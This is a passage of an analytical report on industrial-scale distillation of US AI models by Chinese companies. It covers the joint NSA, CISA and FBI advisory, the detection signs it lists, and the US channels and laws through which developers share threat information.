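Allied agencies also publish warnings together. In April 2026 the US agency joined British, Australian and other partners in publishing guidance on the networks of compromised devices that Chinese hackers use to hide their traffic, according to NSA (2026). Such publications reach everybody at once and give organisations something to search for. They suit a campaign against many victims, but a theft from a single developer calls for a private phone call.

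### Distillation as a test

The closest thing to a public test of these channels involves distillation, or copying a model through its answers. American developers accused Chinese companies of this before the US government did. In early 2025, OpenAI said that it and Microsoft had been banning accounts they suspected of distillation, and that it had investigated companies including DeepSeek, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*.

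In February 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each said they had been victims. Google described an attack of 100,000 queries to its Gemini model. Lawfare reports that Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of about 670 per account. A large campaign spread out like this can look like thousands of moderately busy customers.

The White House made its own accusation in a memo, which Axios covered on 23 April 2026 in *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*. Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, planned to share information with American AI companies about attempts to distil their models, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. He later accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic's Fable model. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China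 of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* dates this to June, and Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* to July.

The most detailed government account followed on 8 September, when NSA, CISA and the FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". Axios had listed DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax among the companies that OpenAI and Anthropic accused earlier in the year, so the advisory named new companies, or at least confirmed more of the earlier accusations.

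Its more useful contribution is to put several developers' losses side by side. Anthropic can see suspicious queries to Claude but not to Gemini. The agencies list the models that several of the companies copied from, and for some companies they also name the model trained partly on the copied answers. They say, for example, that Moonshot AI used data from Claude Fable 5 for Kimi K3. A developer could tell from its logs alone that somebody was collecting answers, but not what that person did with them.

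The agencies want developers to look for patterns that ordinary customers rarely produce. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* lists accounts that run day and night, new subscriptions that reach their limits immediately, and groups of accounts that act in sync. Another sign is a single person's subscription carrying as much traffic as a large business. The agencies also suggest quietly giving suspected copiers worse answers. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* points out that a legitimate heavy customer can look much like a copier, so developers may degrade service for innocent customers.

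All these signs are in records that developers and their suppliers already hold. The government is telling companies what to look for in their own data, and asking them to share findings with cloud platforms and with services that resell access to several models. This advice is useful, but it falls short of an agency telling a developer about a theft that the developer could not have seen.

It is hard to tell how much the agencies found for themselves. They generally state what each company copied without explaining how they know. According to SecureWorld, the advisory refers to industry disclosures about networks of fraudulent accounts and presents no direct evidence that the Chinese state directed the copying. Some details could have come directly from a developer. For instance, MiniMax reportedly switched to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release, which Anthropic would have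 seen in its own traffic.

Other details are harder to trace to a developer's logs. The list for Moonshot AI includes gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI would not see what people did with it on their own computers. An intelligence source could have seen this, but so could a cloud host, and Moonshot AI might have mentioned it publicly. A freely downloadable model also fits awkwardly in a document about taking restricted capabilities.

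The agencies were more open about their sources in October 2026, when they accused Integrity Tech, a Chinese firm, of supporting hackers. CISA said the guidance drew on investigations and on activity seen in three regions, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA, FBI, NSA Flag China's Integrity Tech Cyber Threat*. That is still vague, but readers can tell that the agencies or their partners had investigated the activity.

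At least one part of the distillation advisory cannot be right as written. The agencies say DeepSeek copied from a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, months after DeepSeek released R1. DeepSeek later updated both models, so the agencies may have meant the newer versions and given the wrong dates. The mistake does not undermine the general accusation, which several developers had made independently, but it is a reason not to rely on any single entry.

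Developers probably noticed much of the distillation first, since every query went through their own service or a partner's. They also went public first, but that doesn't prove they detected it first. An agency could have known in 2024 and privately told a developer, which then announced the finding as its own. Or the agencies could have spent the summer of 2026 assembling what developers had given them. The agencies say the copying has gone on "since at least late 2024", but that doesn't show when anyone in government learned of it.

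Distillation is also much easier for a developer to detect than the theft of weights. A distiller has to keep querying the developer's model, so the developer receives evidence of the distillation even if it doesn't recognise it. Someone who has copied the weights never needs to contact the developer again. The Chinese companies also released models that outsiders could examine, which a state with stolen weights need not do. The developers' early accusations are therefore decent evidence that they can recognise misuse of their own services, but weak evidence that they would recognise a theft of weights.

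### The channels that exist now

A developer reporting a theft in the United States would most likely go to the FBI. The American Hospital Association's *Joint Cybersecurity Advisory*, which passes on an August 2026 warning about a Chinese hacking group, directs organisations to the bureau's online complaint centre or a local field office. It lists the details to report as the time and place of the incident, the type of activity and the number of people affected. For copied weights, the number of people affected might be zero, so a developer would do better to call an agent it already knows.

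The FBI and CISA both notify victims, as they did after investigators copied the Salt Typhoon hackers' servers. The NSA's AI Security Center is part of the agency's centre for working with companies, so its staff could talk to a developer directly. None of this obliges an agency to pass on everything it knows, or to do so quickly.

Many industries also have an information-sharing centre that collects warnings and sends them to members. WaterISAC, the centre for American water utilities, forwarded the distillation advisory to its members even though they do not build frontier models. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a similar centre for AI, under the Department of Homeland Security. But in September 2026 SecureWorld wrote that competing AI laboratories had no established way to share information on the scale envisaged in the advisory, and that the agencies had not said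 who should organise one.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, announced in March 2025 that its member companies had signed an agreement to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. But distillers also work through resellers and cloud platforms, and an agreement among developers does not cover all of those.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields companies from certain lawsuits when they share threat data in the ways it allows. Congress let it lapse on 30 September 2025, restored it that November for less than three months, and then extended it to 30 September 2026. Anyone sharing data after that date will need to check whether Congress has renewed it again, and if companies have to consult their lawyers first, that will probably delay their warnings to others.

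The Act also fits theft better than distillation. Its definition of a cybersecurity threat excludes conduct that only breaks consumer terms of service. A distiller who bought an ordinary subscription and only used the answers in a forbidden way might fall outside the definition, although this is harder to argue if the distiller used fake accounts or disguised its location. Hackers who broke into a developer's network to copy model weights would plainly be a threat under the Act, so the developer could share the evidence with the Act's protection if it was in force at the time.
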